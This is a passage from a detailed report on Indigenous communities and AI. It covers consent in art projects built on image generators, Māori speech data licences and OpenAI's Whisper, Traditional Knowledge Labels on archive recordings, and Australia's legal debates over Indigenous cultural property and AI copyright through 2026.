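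The participants wondered whether phones would look different in 50 years, or whether the pictures reflected a belief that Indigenous people do not use digital technology. They could have tested this by generating pictures of non-Indigenous people in the future and looking for phones. One artist, Mariela, offered better evidence when she noticed that Indigenous children in the pictures were always serious, while non-Indigenous children, who were mostly white, were smiling.

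Indigenous Brazilians often call one another *parentes*, or relatives, so the title of AIAI Project's *'These Aren't My Relatives!'* means that the participants did not recognise the people in the pictures. The slides include many of the prompts. Some were only the name of a people, such as "Tikuna" or "Kaingang". One person added, in Portuguese, that the Kaingang are a forest people of Brazil. Another prompt was "Brazil, Indigenous, mud hut, survival, farming", so Midjourney was not the only cause of the rustic pictures.

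The participants also asked whether such art has a soul. Potiguara gives the example of an Indigenous artisan making a necklace for a particular person. The artisan chooses the seeds in the forest and thinks of that person while making it, and people believe that this process gives the necklace life. Potiguara leaves open whether a picture from Midjourney can have a soul in the same way, but regards the person who writes a prompt as a co-author with the software, because the software makes nothing without one.

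Rauh, Pitman and De Berduccy (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous (Self-)Representation* that, despite the poor pictures, many participants were enthusiastic about how much control they had over representing themselves. Someone who dislikes an outsider's photograph of their community usually cannot change it, but they can reject a generated picture and try another prompt. However, the project sought participants who were curious about AI, so it does not show how Indigenous South Americans in general would react.

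### A model of their own

In early 2024 the team began designing its own image generator with Immersive Networks, an artists' collective. The tool is based on Stable Diffusion and runs offline. Participants can train custom models on things such as their textile patterns, clothing or facial features, then use the models to generate pictures.

This gives them more control than they had with Midjourney, where anyone could find the project's pictures by searching for "aiaiindigeneity". But Rauh and colleagues explain that logins and passwords are made for individual users, which is awkward when people look after designs together. Internet connections are also unreliable, and some participants have to view the pictures on small, often broken phone screens.

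The University of Leeds' *INDIGENIA* describes a January 2024 workshop in Maringá, southern Brazil, where some of the artists and other Indigenous people wrote a manifesto for a better digital life. Its seven points include limits on the use of data without their permission, and algorithms that avoid stereotyping or falsifying their cultures. They want Indigenous people to help design software and devices, but oppose imposing digital tools on people who don't want them. They also object to the commercialisation of their cultures and call for environmentally responsible AI, so they share some of the concerns of Anadol's critics.

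The new tool does not fully meet these demands, because it uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web pictures mostly without their makers' permission. The team could avoid this only by training a model from scratch on pictures it had permission to use. That would take far more pictures, money and energy, and the University of Leeds' *AIAI* puts the whole project's value at £56,000. A smaller model might be affordable but would probably make worse pictures.

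People who praise the project also differ over what would improve AI. The Mexican academic Rubria Rocha de Luna writes on the page for the project's book, *Artificial Intelligence, Art and Indigeneity* (University of London Press), that adding data and refining prompts does not achieve true inclusion. Karuãn Tenteneady, an Indigenous software developer in Brazil, thinks Indigenous people should next build their own knowledge bases, which could make future AI systems more accurate. He created a social network, Etnias, for this purpose. The two positions are compatible if Indigenous people control the additional data, but members of a social network may disagree about using it to train AI.

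### How the two projects compare

| | *Winds of Yawanawa* | AIAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Chiefs and the two artists agreed | Participants agreed as individuals |
| Control of the data | Anadol's studio trained the model; later control is unclear | Midjourney at first, then an offline tool |
| Authorship | "Yawanawa & Refik Anadol" | Individuals receive credit for prompts and chapters |
| Payment | $2.5 million for the community, according to Anadol | Research grants; participants' fees are unclear |
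| Withdrawal | No known right; buyers own the 2023 works | No known right; deleting a customised model should be possible |

Crediting the Yawanawá as a people recognises that the sisters did not invent their visual tradition alone. But it also makes the sisters less prominent, and Chief Nixiwaka, rather than the sisters, signed the buyers' prints. The 2026 show improves on this by including canvases and prints under the sisters' names.

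AIAI credits individuals more clearly. University of London Press lists chapters in the book by six Indigenous participants, including "From an Account of One's Own to a Model of One's Own" by Haylly Zamora Aray. Their chapters appear in Spanish or Portuguese as well as English. The researchers still edited the book, and Pitman wrote all of its opening part.

Neither project is clearly better overall. The Yawanawá received far more money, while AIAI's participants had more freedom to criticise the technology publicly. A community that wants a school may reasonably prefer the Yawanawá project's arrangement.

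### Who can agree for the Yawanawá?

Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments should seek consent through a people's own representative institutions. If an artist follows the same principle, the chiefs are the obvious people to ask, and outsiders should be slow to question how the Yawanawá choose them.

But the chiefs may not have represented everyone. Anadol counts three villages, while Verse says Instituto Nixiwaka represents two, Aldeia Sagrada and Nova Esperança. The third village may well have agreed in some other way. Di Liscia quotes no Yawanawá critics, but she put her question only to people involved in the project, so this is weak evidence that there are none.

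Suppose somebody in the third village objected. As in the kimono dispute, if every objector had a veto, the strictest members would decide. If any willing member could agree for everyone, an artist could keep asking until someone said yes. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the majority could give away a design that one family has a duty to protect.

It makes more sense to let the material determine whose agreement is needed. The sisters can decide about their own drawings, unless they contain anything that Yawanawá rules restrict. Traditional chants may belong to several villages, so Anadol would need to ask whoever keeps them. Crediting the work to "Yawanawa" presents it as the whole people's, so it calls for the widest agreement. If one village refused, the partners could credit only the villages that took part.

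General permission is not enough for restricted material, because outsiders also need someone from the community to explain what not to show. Potiguara recounts how the Brazilian broadcaster TV Globo showed parts of a Bororo funeral ritual that Bororo women are not supposed to know about. In 2009 Paulinho Ecerae Kadojeba, who is Bororo, released his own video of the ritual with those parts cut.

AIAI's participants avoided claiming to represent their peoples. They began the manifesto by saying that they wrote from their individual perspectives, and they asked that Indigenous peoples select their own representatives for any bodies that regulate technology. Speaking only for oneself is a good rule for a manifesto but works less well for training a model. A weaver can agree to a model of her own face, but the patterns she weaves may also belong to her neighbours. Rauh and colleagues therefore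 discuss both individual and collective authorship.

Requiring collective approval also limits individual artists. A Yawanawá painter who needs the agreement of three villages has less freedom than Anadol, who can paint whatever he likes. A young artist who disagrees with her elders may have a legitimate grievance, and a developer who talks only to chiefs will never hear it. Anadol was right to work with both artists and leaders. If a serious dispute remains over one song or pattern, it seems best to leave that item out for now and continue with the rest of the project, since it is easy to add later but hard to remove from a trained model.

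### Does a yes in 2023 cover a new model?

The sisters made their paintings for a series of 1,000 works. If Anadol's studio still has the model, it could generate another thousand works, or a pattern for hotel wallpaper. The sisters' agreement to one series should not automatically cover wallpaper, just as Banduk Marika's permission to print her work in a teaching portfolio did not cover carpets.

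*The Forest Remembers* is an easier case because it uses the original works and the Yawanawá are again taking part. It would be a harder case if the studio trained a new model on the 1,000 videos and used it for another client. Buyers might complain that this made their limited series less special, but any protection this gave the Yawanawá would be incidental. A stranger could also copy the videos from a sales site and train a model on them, since an NFT records who owns a work but doesn't prevent copying.

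Broader consent would be more practical, because nobody can list every future use in advance and asking the whole community each time would be slow. Medical researchers face a similar problem with stored blood samples, and some ask donors for broad consent to future studies that an ethics committee must approve. The Yawanawá could likewise let a body they trust decide on new uses. But unlimited permission given in 2023 would hardly be informed, because few people then knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do. A new model or product should need a new agreement, even if a small committee can give it. A licence could include this requirement.

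Consent is harder to withdraw after training than to refuse beforehand, because training spreads each picture's influence across the model's weights and a developer cannot just take one painting out. The reliable remedy is to delete the model and train another without that painting. This would be very expensive for a large commercial generator but practical for a small model trained on one artist's textiles. AIAI could therefore offer its participants a meaningful right to withdraw their designs from future pictures, though it could not recall copies of its book that people have already downloaded.

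## Community licences and labels for recordings, designs and stories

The Yawanawá knew the artist who trained a model on their paintings and could discuss terms with him. Most communities never meet the developers who might use their recordings and stories, so some attach terms to the material in advance. They may use a licence, which people must accept before getting access, or labels, which state the community's wishes but have no legal force.

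### The Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster that Peter-Lucas Jones runs, belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Its article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes an archive of thousands of hours of audio. Transcribing native speakers by hand was so slow that in 2018 Te Hiku began teaching computers Māori. According to *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022), large technology companies did not yet see the language as profitable, so Te Hiku had to build its own models.

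Over ten days that year, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech for the project. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that the community then had to take explicit steps to keep companies from getting the recordings. Te Hiku now attaches versions of its Kaitiakitanga (roughly, "guardianship") licence to its tools and data. Te Hiku says it does not own the data it holds, and that looking after a recording includes respecting the speaker's ancestry and relationship with the broadcaster.

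One version of the Kaitiakitanga licence, Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, covers a service that lets other people's software use Te Hiku's language tools. Te Hiku remains the guardian of the service, and people may get access if their intentions fit *tikanga*, Māori customs and protocols. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the prohibited uses: surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori text or speech, mining Māori data, and anything else that conflicts with Māori control of data. Applicants must sign a binding agreement not to do any of these.

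Under another clause, users remain the guardians of the recordings they send in and can decide whether Te Hiku may use them to improve the service. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, for its transcription website, has a similar clause and also forbids using the site to build Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise a company could use Kaituhi to transcribe years of Māori radio and train a rival model on the transcripts.

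Rongo, an app that teaches pronunciation, has different terms. Recordings stay on the learner's phone unless the learner chooses to share them. Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of any shared recordings and may use them to improve its speech models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation, but only for purposes that fit tikanga and help revive, preserve and promote the language.

Te Hiku considered and rejected open licensing, which lets anyone reuse material. According to its licence, public tools and data are valuable, but most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from them. A company with a large data centre can do far more with 300 free hours of speech than a village school can. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, expects such companies to "sell it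 back to our own people". Craig compares this to the surveying and taking of Māori land. People at Papawai Marae, a community meeting place, are considering how to get back data about their land and water and host it there.

The licence leaves a lot to Te Hiku's judgement. A developer cannot tell from the text whether a phrasebook app for tourists, for example, would fit tikanga, and has to ask Te Hiku, much as one would ask a custodian. This lets Te Hiku deal with uses that nobody foresaw, but requests can pile up at a small organisation. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that Te Hiku cannot answer every request and puts Indigenous communities and their supporters first.

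### Whisper learns Māori without Te Hiku

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a multilingual speech recognition model. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. That is more than four times what Māori speakers had recorded in their ten days. It is not clear from this description whose voices these were, or whether Te Hiku's own broadcasts were among them.

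Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with the essay *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Willison (2023), a programmer, quotes its main questions: where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result. According to a summary by Best of AI, Te Hiku also trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English, which greatly reduced its errors, but said that for ethical reasons it would not use such a model in its products. Te Hiku had an alternative in its own model, which transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* on the blog of the chipmaker Nvidia.

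On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user called mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used, then retraining Whisper without the Māori language. Someone replied that this version of Whisper was English-only and said where to find the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had retrained the multilingual version, people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

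Whisper weakened the licence because anyone who wants to transcribe Māori radio in bulk can now do so without using Kaituhi or accepting its terms.

Māori disagree about how much this matters. Karaitiana Taiuru, who advises on Māori data and AI, has written Kaitiakitanga licences of his own. But he argues on his blog that the Māori language does not belong to any person or tribe, or even to Māori, and that everyone should use it everywhere. He says nobody can colonise it. He worries more about licensed interpreters and native speakers, who stand to lose the most from automation.

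These positions are closer than they look, because Te Hiku's licences restrict recordings and tools but do not stop anyone from speaking Māori. Taiuru also gives a reason to want local models. In *AI and data governance* (2025), he writes that generative AI is now very good at Māori but has developed "its own dialect". Te Hiku aims to pass on the Māori of the far north, including phrases found only there, and a model trained on whatever is online could easily miss those phrases.

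### Labels for material in other people's archives

Te Hiku can set terms because it holds the recordings. Many communities' songs and stories are in museums and libraries, and the communities often do not own the copyright and so cannot license them. Local Contexts, a non-profit registered in the Navajo Nation, created its Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels for this situation, and a community can use one without owning the copyright.

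Local Contexts (2023) lists 20 TK Labels, along with 10 Biocultural Labels for material such as plant specimens and genetic data. Local Contexts' *TK Labels* divides the 20 into provenance labels, which identify the people with authority over the material, and permission labels, which describe the uses they generally accept. A label can mark material as sacred, as for use only by men or only by women, or as belonging to a season. A seasonal label could supply the information that a story is meant for winter, which is lost when a chatbot retells it at another time of year.

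Each label has a standard icon, a title and description that the community can rewrite in its own language, and a permanent identifier that software can read. Only a community's authorised representatives, not an individual Indigenous researcher, can apply a label. This avoids treating one willing member as speaking for the whole people. Some communities set up a committee to approve the wording and others send it to their tribal council, so the process can take months.

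Institutions and researchers use Notices instead of labels. They use the fixed wording of a Notice to disclose that Indigenous people may have rights or interests in the material. Local Contexts lets institutions apply most Notices without a community's approval, because they are often placeholders until the community adds its own labels. An archive can connect its catalogue to the Local Contexts system so that changes to a label appear automatically, or download a copy of the label that doesn't update.

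### The Passamaquoddy cylinders

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took a wax-cylinder phonograph to Calais, Maine, to try it out before an expedition. Over three days he recorded songs and stories from members of the Passamaquoddy Tribe, mainly Peter Selmore and Newell Josephs. The Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices* says he filled 36 cylinders, of which 31 survive. They are the oldest known surviving field recordings of any people's culture.

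The cylinders went to a Harvard museum and then, in the 1970s, to the Library of Congress. The tribe learned about them only in the 1980s, according to the Maine Secretary of State. It then discovered that sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years.

The Library made new digital copies in 2015 and removed much of the noise, so fluent speakers could make out far more of the words. Bangor Daily News' *The first recorded Native American songs were captured in Calais in 1890* (2019) describes them transcribing songs and stories, some of which the tribe had not heard for generations. The speakers also helped correct the Library's catalogue, as a 2018 post on the Library of Congress blog explains. In one example from Passamaquoddy People's *1890 Passamaquoddy Phonograph Recordings*, Fewkes had left a song unidentified, and someone later called it a war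 song. The tribe's website now gives the song's Passamaquoddy title, which is the name of Chief Francis Joseph Neptune.

The tribe controls how the collection is presented and has adapted several TK Labels for it. It uses *Elihtasik* ("how it is done") to ask users to credit the right person or the tribe, and *Ekehkimkewey* to mark material that people may use for education. With *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("this is not sold"), it asks outsiders not to make money from a recording.

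### CARE and FAIR

The labels are a way of applying the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance, which are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The name echoes FAIR, an older set of principles for sharing research data so that it is findable, accessible, interoperable (easy to combine with data from other systems) and reusable.

FAIR describes properties of the data, so an archive could satisfy it without speaking to the people in its recordings. A clear, well-catalogued copy of the Passamaquoddy funeral ceremony would rate well under FAIR. CARE also covers who benefits and who has the authority to decide, so the tribe could tell the archive to take the recording offline.

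The FAIR and CARE principles can work together. DivSeek International's *The Traditional Knowledge & BioCultural Labels Initiative* says the labels support both. Good catalogue records help communities find things that museums have mislabelled, and FAIR does not require free access for everyone. CARE conflicts more directly with the open-data ideal that anyone may reuse data for any purpose. According to Animikii, scholars at the University of Alberta argued in 2026 that open data and AI training can repeat old patterns of extraction unless Indigenous people consent at every stage.

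### From the archive to a training set

A developer could easily lose these terms, as one labelled recording shows. In the Library of Congress recording *Passamaquoddy story of the Fisher and the Sable, part 4*, Peter Selmore speaks for two minutes and 33 seconds. The catalogue page lists all three labels in a field called "Rights Advisory". It says that the tribe "requests" that users follow them, and leaves users to work out their own legal position.

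A developer collecting speech may use a crawler, a program that copies web pages and files automatically. The crawler may save the whole page, including the labels. But the labels are in the page's text, so they are lost when the developer extracts the audio, unless someone has also written them into the sound file.

The developer next lists the recordings in a table, perhaps with columns for language, length and licence. The licence column is probably meant for standard entries such as "public domain". Nobody has planned for "Ma yut monuwasiw", so a script may well leave the field blank.

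Training software often cuts long recordings into short clips. With 30-second clips, Selmore's story becomes five clips and a three-second remainder. Only the first would include the English announcement that this is a Passamaquoddy story, so an English speaker could not tell from the others whose story it is. Training then uses the clips to make small changes to the model's weights, which do not keep a label for each recording.

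Nobody has shown that this recording is in a training set, but crawlers do visit such archives. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026) discusses the problem for the Digital Archive of Indigenous Language Persistence. A crawler can collect Indigenous material without targeting it. Tim Green writes in *Scraped Without Asking* that crawlers treat such collections as ordinary text, images and audio.

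Archives can make licence terms harder to lose by putting them in the material itself. A New Zealand government lab, which uses the Kaitiakitanga licence with Te Hiku's permission, includes the wording in images, reports and videos, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. An archive could likewise add a spoken notice to each recording, but a developer could cut it out, and even if it stayed in, the notice would not oblige anyone to follow the terms.

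| Terms | Who sets them | Who must follow them | What a breach may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo agreement | Te Hiku Media | Whoever signs it | Loss of access and a claim for breach of contract |
| Copyright licence | The copyright owner | Anyone who needs the owner's permission | A claim for infringement |
| TK Label | The community | Nobody, legally | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Notice | An institution or researcher | Nobody, legally | Criticism and loss of trust |

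A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a signatory leaked Māori recordings, Te Hiku could sue the signatory for breach of contract, but it would need another claim, such as copyright, against a stranger who trained a model on the leaked copies. Courts usually base contract damages on financial loss, which is hard to calculate for recordings that Te Hiku never meant to sell. A court order to stop using the recordings might be more useful to Te Hiku than damages.

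Copyright binds people who have no agreement with the owner, but a copyright licence has no effect on uses that the law already permits. Creative Commons, which writes the best-known open licences, states this in their terms. A developer in a country with a text and data mining exception might therefore be free to ignore a licence that forbids AI training. Selmore's recording may be out of copyright, so a company that sold a product based on it might owe the tribe nothing.

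### Songs in the datasets

In June 2026 the *Atlantic* journalist Alex Reisner reported on four song datasets that AI developers were sharing. One has 12 million songs, another has nine million, and the other two have more than 100,000 each (Jenke, 2026, *Thousands Of Australian Artists' Songs Stolen In AI Data Heist*).

APRA AMCOS collects royalties for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand. Its *Songs from Midnight Oil, Cold Chisel, Sia & more stolen* (2026) names many Indigenous artists whose work appears in datasets, including Yothu Yindi, Gurrumul, Warumpi Band and Christine Anu, and the Māori musicians Maisey Rika and Horomona Horo. APRA AMCOS says the songs went into AI training systems, but Jenke points out that a song's presence in a dataset does not prove that anyone trained a model on it.

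These artists have a stronger legal position than the Passamaquoddy. Their recordings are recent and have identifiable owners, and in October 2025 Australia decided against a text and data mining exception. Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, wants AI companies to negotiate licences and pay for the music.

Payment would suit many songwriters, but it would not settle everything for Indigenous musicians. Leah Flanagan, who directs APRA AMCOS's Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander programmes, said that both protocols and copyright govern their recordings, and that some of the material has never been available for commercial use "by anyone, on any terms". If APRA AMCOS licensed its whole catalogue to an AI company for one fee, the deal might include material that Flanagan wants to keep off the market. To prevent this, APRA AMCOS would first have to ask the communities which songs to leave out.

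Hinewehi Mohi, the organisation's director of Māori membership, said that scraping strips music of its context and that the music's integrity "cannot truly be restored" afterwards. A royalty would not address that complaint.

### Are unenforceable labels worth having?

The Library of Congress corrected its records and published the Passamaquoddy's terms beside the recordings, although no copyright licence from the tribe required it to. Kukutai accepts that the labels are not legally enforceable, but values them as a resource for institutions and researchers who want to do the right thing. These users often don't know what a community wants, and can find out from a label. Labels also make it harder for others to plead ignorance.

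The labels have machine-readable identifiers, so a developer could program a crawler to skip labelled files. *TK Labels*, an entry in an unsigned catalogue of data licences, describes them as a "preference signal" that is not specific to AI. A government could later require developers to check for the labels, which would be easier if thousands of archives already used them.

A community that trusts the labels might agree to put recordings online, then lose control of them when a crawler copies them. If a ceremony must never reach outsiders, the archive should keep recordings of it offline.

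But closing archives has drawbacks, including for the communities themselves. According to Te Hiku's own article, people who withhold knowledge to protect it may keep it from their own people and stop it from being passed on. About 84 percent of the members of Te Hiku's tribes live outside the far north, so a recording available only at the station would reach few of them. Only about 12 percent of Passamaquoddy tribal members are fluent in their language. A 2024 post on the Library of Congress blog describes the film producer Daniel Golding listening to his great-grandfather sing a deer song in Quechan. "There's nobody left in the community that sings them," Golding said.

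Developers of African speech data face the same choice. *Swivuriso* (2025), which presents a South African speech dataset, explains that its makers chose an open licence because they wanted openness, and acknowledges that the choice shows the shortcomings of such licences. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) raises the concern that companies profit from open African data, but also that paywalls would shut out African developers. It proposes a licence, partly inspired by Kaitiakitanga licences, with an open part and a commercial part.

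Te Hiku's terms have not stopped research. *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database* (2022) describes a speech project that researchers carried out in consultation with Te Hiku and under the Kaitiakitanga licence. But this is only one project, and the guardians welcomed it. A linguist who wanted to publish a harsh assessment of Te Hiku's models might have more trouble getting the data, and a study abandoned for that reason would probably go unreported.

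A community can also revive its language without opening its recordings to everyone. Between 1983 and 1988, staff from the Library's cylinder project visited about 100 tribal communities and gave them cassette copies of their ancestors' recordings. An archive could do the same today with password-protected files, though someone would have to decide who gets a password. A descendant who grew up far away and has no contact with the tribe might struggle to get one.

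## Australia's attempt to write community ownership into law

A community needs a law to make its terms binding on outsiders. Aboriginal artists have taken several disputes over their designs to the Federal Court of Australia, and in two decisions in the 1990s the court took account of the artist's community as well as the artist. But both cases were about copies of particular paintings, which limits their use against image generators.

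### Carpets and fabric

In *Milpurrurru v Indofurn* (1994), the carpets case, three living artists, including George Milpurrurru and Banduk Marika, and the estates of five who had died sued a Perth company that had imported carpets from Vietnam reproducing their pictures. Some carpets had simplified designs, but Justice John von Doussa held that these still contained a substantial part of the originals, which is enough for copyright infringement. The company had also misled its customers, because labels on the carpets falsely said that the artists received royalties.

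Von Doussa awarded the artists about A$188,000. This included A$70,000 in additional damages, partly for harm they had suffered within their own communities, where people could hold them responsible for the carpets. He made a single award so that the artists could divide it according to their customs. The court therefore considered Aboriginal law when it assessed the damage, although the company had infringed ordinary copyright. The company was insolvent, and the artists never received the money.

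*Bulun Bulun v R & T Textiles* (1998) concerned fabric printed with John Bulun Bulun's painting of magpie geese at a waterhole. The textile company admitted infringing his copyright. The remaining claim, brought by the same George Milpurrurru on behalf of the Ganalbingu people, was that the clan had rights in the painting too.

Von Doussa, who also heard this case, rejected group ownership of the copyright. He found no trust either, because nobody had intended Bulun Bulun to hold the copyright for the clan. But he decided that Bulun Bulun owed the clan a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty like the one a company director owes the company. Because the clan had allowed him to use its ritual knowledge, Bulun Bulun could not exploit the painting in ways that broke Ganalbingu law, and he had to take reasonable steps against infringers. He had met this duty by suing, so the clan needed no further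 order. Von Doussa suggested that if an artist failed to act, a court might let the clan sue the infringer.

An AI picture in an Arnhem Land style usually reproduces no identifiable part of any one painting, so a copyright claim against it would fail. A claim for cultural harm like the one in the carpets case would fail too, because the court awarded those damages on top of damages for copying. The fiduciary duty doesn't help much either, because it binds an artist to whom the clan has entrusted its knowledge and doesn't extend to a stranger who types a prompt.

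The two cases are more useful for challenging AI training. A developer who copies a photograph of Bulun Bulun's painting into a training set in Australia reproduces the whole work. If the copyright owner did nothing, the clan could try the route von Doussa suggested. But Australian copyright law does not govern copying in other countries, and the best-known image generators come from companies based overseas.

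### A law without a bill

In 2003 the Australian government tried to go further than the courts had, circulating a draft bill on Indigenous communal moral rights. The bill would have let a community demand credit for a work and object to degrading treatment of it. But the community would first have needed an agreement with the artist, so it could have done nothing about an outsider who did not want to sign one. The government never introduced the bill.

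Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young proposed a much stronger measure in 2019, but her bill did not pass. It would have banned the sale of goods bearing Indigenous cultural expressions unless an Indigenous artist or community had supplied them or agreed to the arrangement. A seller could have broken that rule without copying anything, so it might have covered a T-shirt with AI-generated dots on it.

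The current government promised a stand-alone law on Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP) in its 2023 cultural policy, *Revive*. It plans to deal first with fake art, merchandise and souvenirs, and with the rest of ICIP in later stages. According to the Office for the Arts, the government has provided A$13.4 million over four years for the work, including grants and education. Officials met with communities across the country from March to June 2024, and a working group of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander experts is advising them.

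People had expected a bill in 2025, but in July 2026 the Office for the Arts was still "exploring legislative options", and there is no sign that the government has introduced a bill since. Without a published draft, it is unclear exactly what the law would forbid or whether it would cover AI output.

The law's effect on AI-generated art will depend heavily on the design the government chooses. One possibility is compulsory labelling of imitations, which the Productivity Commission recommended in 2022. Such a rule could apply to a fridge magnet with a dot painting on it, whether the painting was generated by AI or painted by a factory worker. It would probably not apply to the fake Wandjina on Facebook, which was neither a souvenir nor for sale. Digital downloads from stock photo sites would be a borderline case, because the law might not count them as merchandise.

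The Commission also proposed a new cultural right, which would let traditional owners take action when someone used their cultural expressions in new works without authorisation. This could give the Wandjina's custodians a claim over an accurate AI copy. They might have more trouble making a claim over the Facebook figure, which looked little like a Wandjina. If an image generator mixed the styles of a dozen desert peoples, a court might find that it had not used any particular group's expression. A sensible law would probably need both labelling for generic imitations and a right to refuse the use of designs with identifiable custodians.

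Defining the terms will also be difficult. The Office for the Arts uses ICIP, traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions interchangeably, which is fine on an information page, but a statute would have to separate them. For example, a rule about goods that carry designs would not cover a chatbot that tells a restricted story.

### Ruling out the exception

Copyright reform has moved faster, mainly because AI companies and the creative industries both want an answer. A Senate committee that spent most of 2024 on an inquiry into AI wanted developers to disclose which copyright works they trained on and to pay for them. The Copyright Agency (2024), which collects fees for authors, publishers and visual artists, welcomed the committee's report that November for criticising the "unprecedented theft" of creators' work by overseas developers.

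Parliament of Australia's *Final report* also recommends more public money for home-grown AI, with a focus on areas where Australia has an advantage and on "unique First Nations perspectives". Communities might welcome such funding, but the recommendation treats their culture as something that could help Australia compete, and they would still need a way to refuse the use of that culture.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission was considering a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy works for AI training without permission or payment. Harley (2025) warned in a National Indigenous Times opinion piece, *AI must not be allowed to exploit Indigenous culture*, that the exception would give technology companies a "green light" to scrape creative work, including work by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people.

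The government rejected the exception on 26 October. The Attorney-General's Department said that the decision gave creators certainty, and that an advisory group would consider whether Australia should have a new paid collective licensing system for AI. The government had therefore ruled out free training, but could still allow paid training without the owner's agreement.

Its consultation paper set out three kinds of licence. Under voluntary licensing, which is close to the current position, a developer has to find the owner and make a deal. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society that represents many owners in a field can also license the work of people who never joined. The law firm Thomson Geer explains that owners could still exclude their material. Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use and the developer pays. Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG ‘Copyright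 and AI Consultation Paper’* (2025) points out that owners cannot refuse a statutory licence.

The responses did not divide neatly between technology companies and artists. AIIA (2025), a submission from a technology industry association, supported voluntary licensing and opposed the other two options, arguing that they would disrupt a developing market and deter investment. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, wanted the extended licence and argued that smaller copyright holders needed better access to licensing.

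Screenrights has a good point. An AI company can license a million articles in one deal with a large publisher, but it is unlikely to negotiate with a painter in Maningrida for a dozen bark paintings. According to APRA AMCOS, the music collecting society, no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. AIIA says voluntary deals are already working in various sectors. Both could be true if developers are making their deals overseas or with other industries, but those deals would not help the painter much.

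The Australian Government (2026) tabled its formal response to the Senate inquiry on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the committee's final report. By then the debate had shifted from whether developers should pay creators to whether creators could refuse them.

### "AI on Australian Terms"

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to settle that question in the creators' favour. He said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of its price, and called anything less theft. The government had not yet passed a law to this effect. Ministers were still considering all three kinds of licence and expected to have draft legislation in early 2027, according to *No free pass for AI*, a summary by the law firm Hamilton Locke. *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity* (Morrow, 2026) is written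 as though the law had already passed.

Then, on 15 September, the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options:

- A company could train on any unprotected Australian material once it had made financial deals with enough rights companies.
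- A company would make deals with collecting societies and similar organisations, which would also provide rights to the work of non-members in the same industry.

Under both options, people who wanted to keep their work out of AI training would have to "digitally protect" it. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokesperson, called this "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Hanson-Young accused the government of secretly consulting on how to appease technology companies. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. That same month, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said she preferred voluntary licensing.

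Technology companies had their own reasons to push for change. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia unless the country could get past its "copyright barriers". Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS replied that his organisation wanted training to happen in Australia under licence, and would negotiate a price once companies said what they needed.

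That offer is reasonable for most pop songs, but a price does not help with the Indigenous material that, according to his colleague Leah Flanagan, was in some cases not available on any terms.

The creative industries protested over the next two months. A letter to Albanese published by the News/Media Alliance (2026) complained that the plans would reverse the default and let companies take work without asking. ArtsHub's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026) objected that an opt-out forces creators to act to keep rights they already have. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) argued that the plans would reduce copyright from an exclusive right to a claim on an untested fund. It also noted that the Productivity Commission itself now recommended waiting three years before creating any exemption for AI.

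A former head of Australia's competition regulator warned of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). The challenge would likely rely on the Australian constitution's requirement of "just terms" when the federal parliament acquires property. An artist who owns a copyright could make this argument, but a clan might find it harder, since von Doussa held that Bulun Bulun's clan did not own the copyright in his painting.

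### Recommendation 31

The Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence tabled its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, on 24 November 2026. In Recommendation 31, the main one on copyright, the committee asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for rights holders and creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply (Bansal, 2026, *AI is learning from creators’ work*). Related recommendations deal with transparency about training data and with AI-generated likenesses.

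This falls well short of community ownership. A clan whose design has no copyright is not a rights holder in the usual legal sense, and a creation ancestor would be hard to count as a creator the scheme could pay. Read literally, the recommendation would also not cover image generators or any model trained outside Australia. The likeness proposal might help a real person whose face was copied, but Bush Legend's presenter does not seem to have been copied from anyone.

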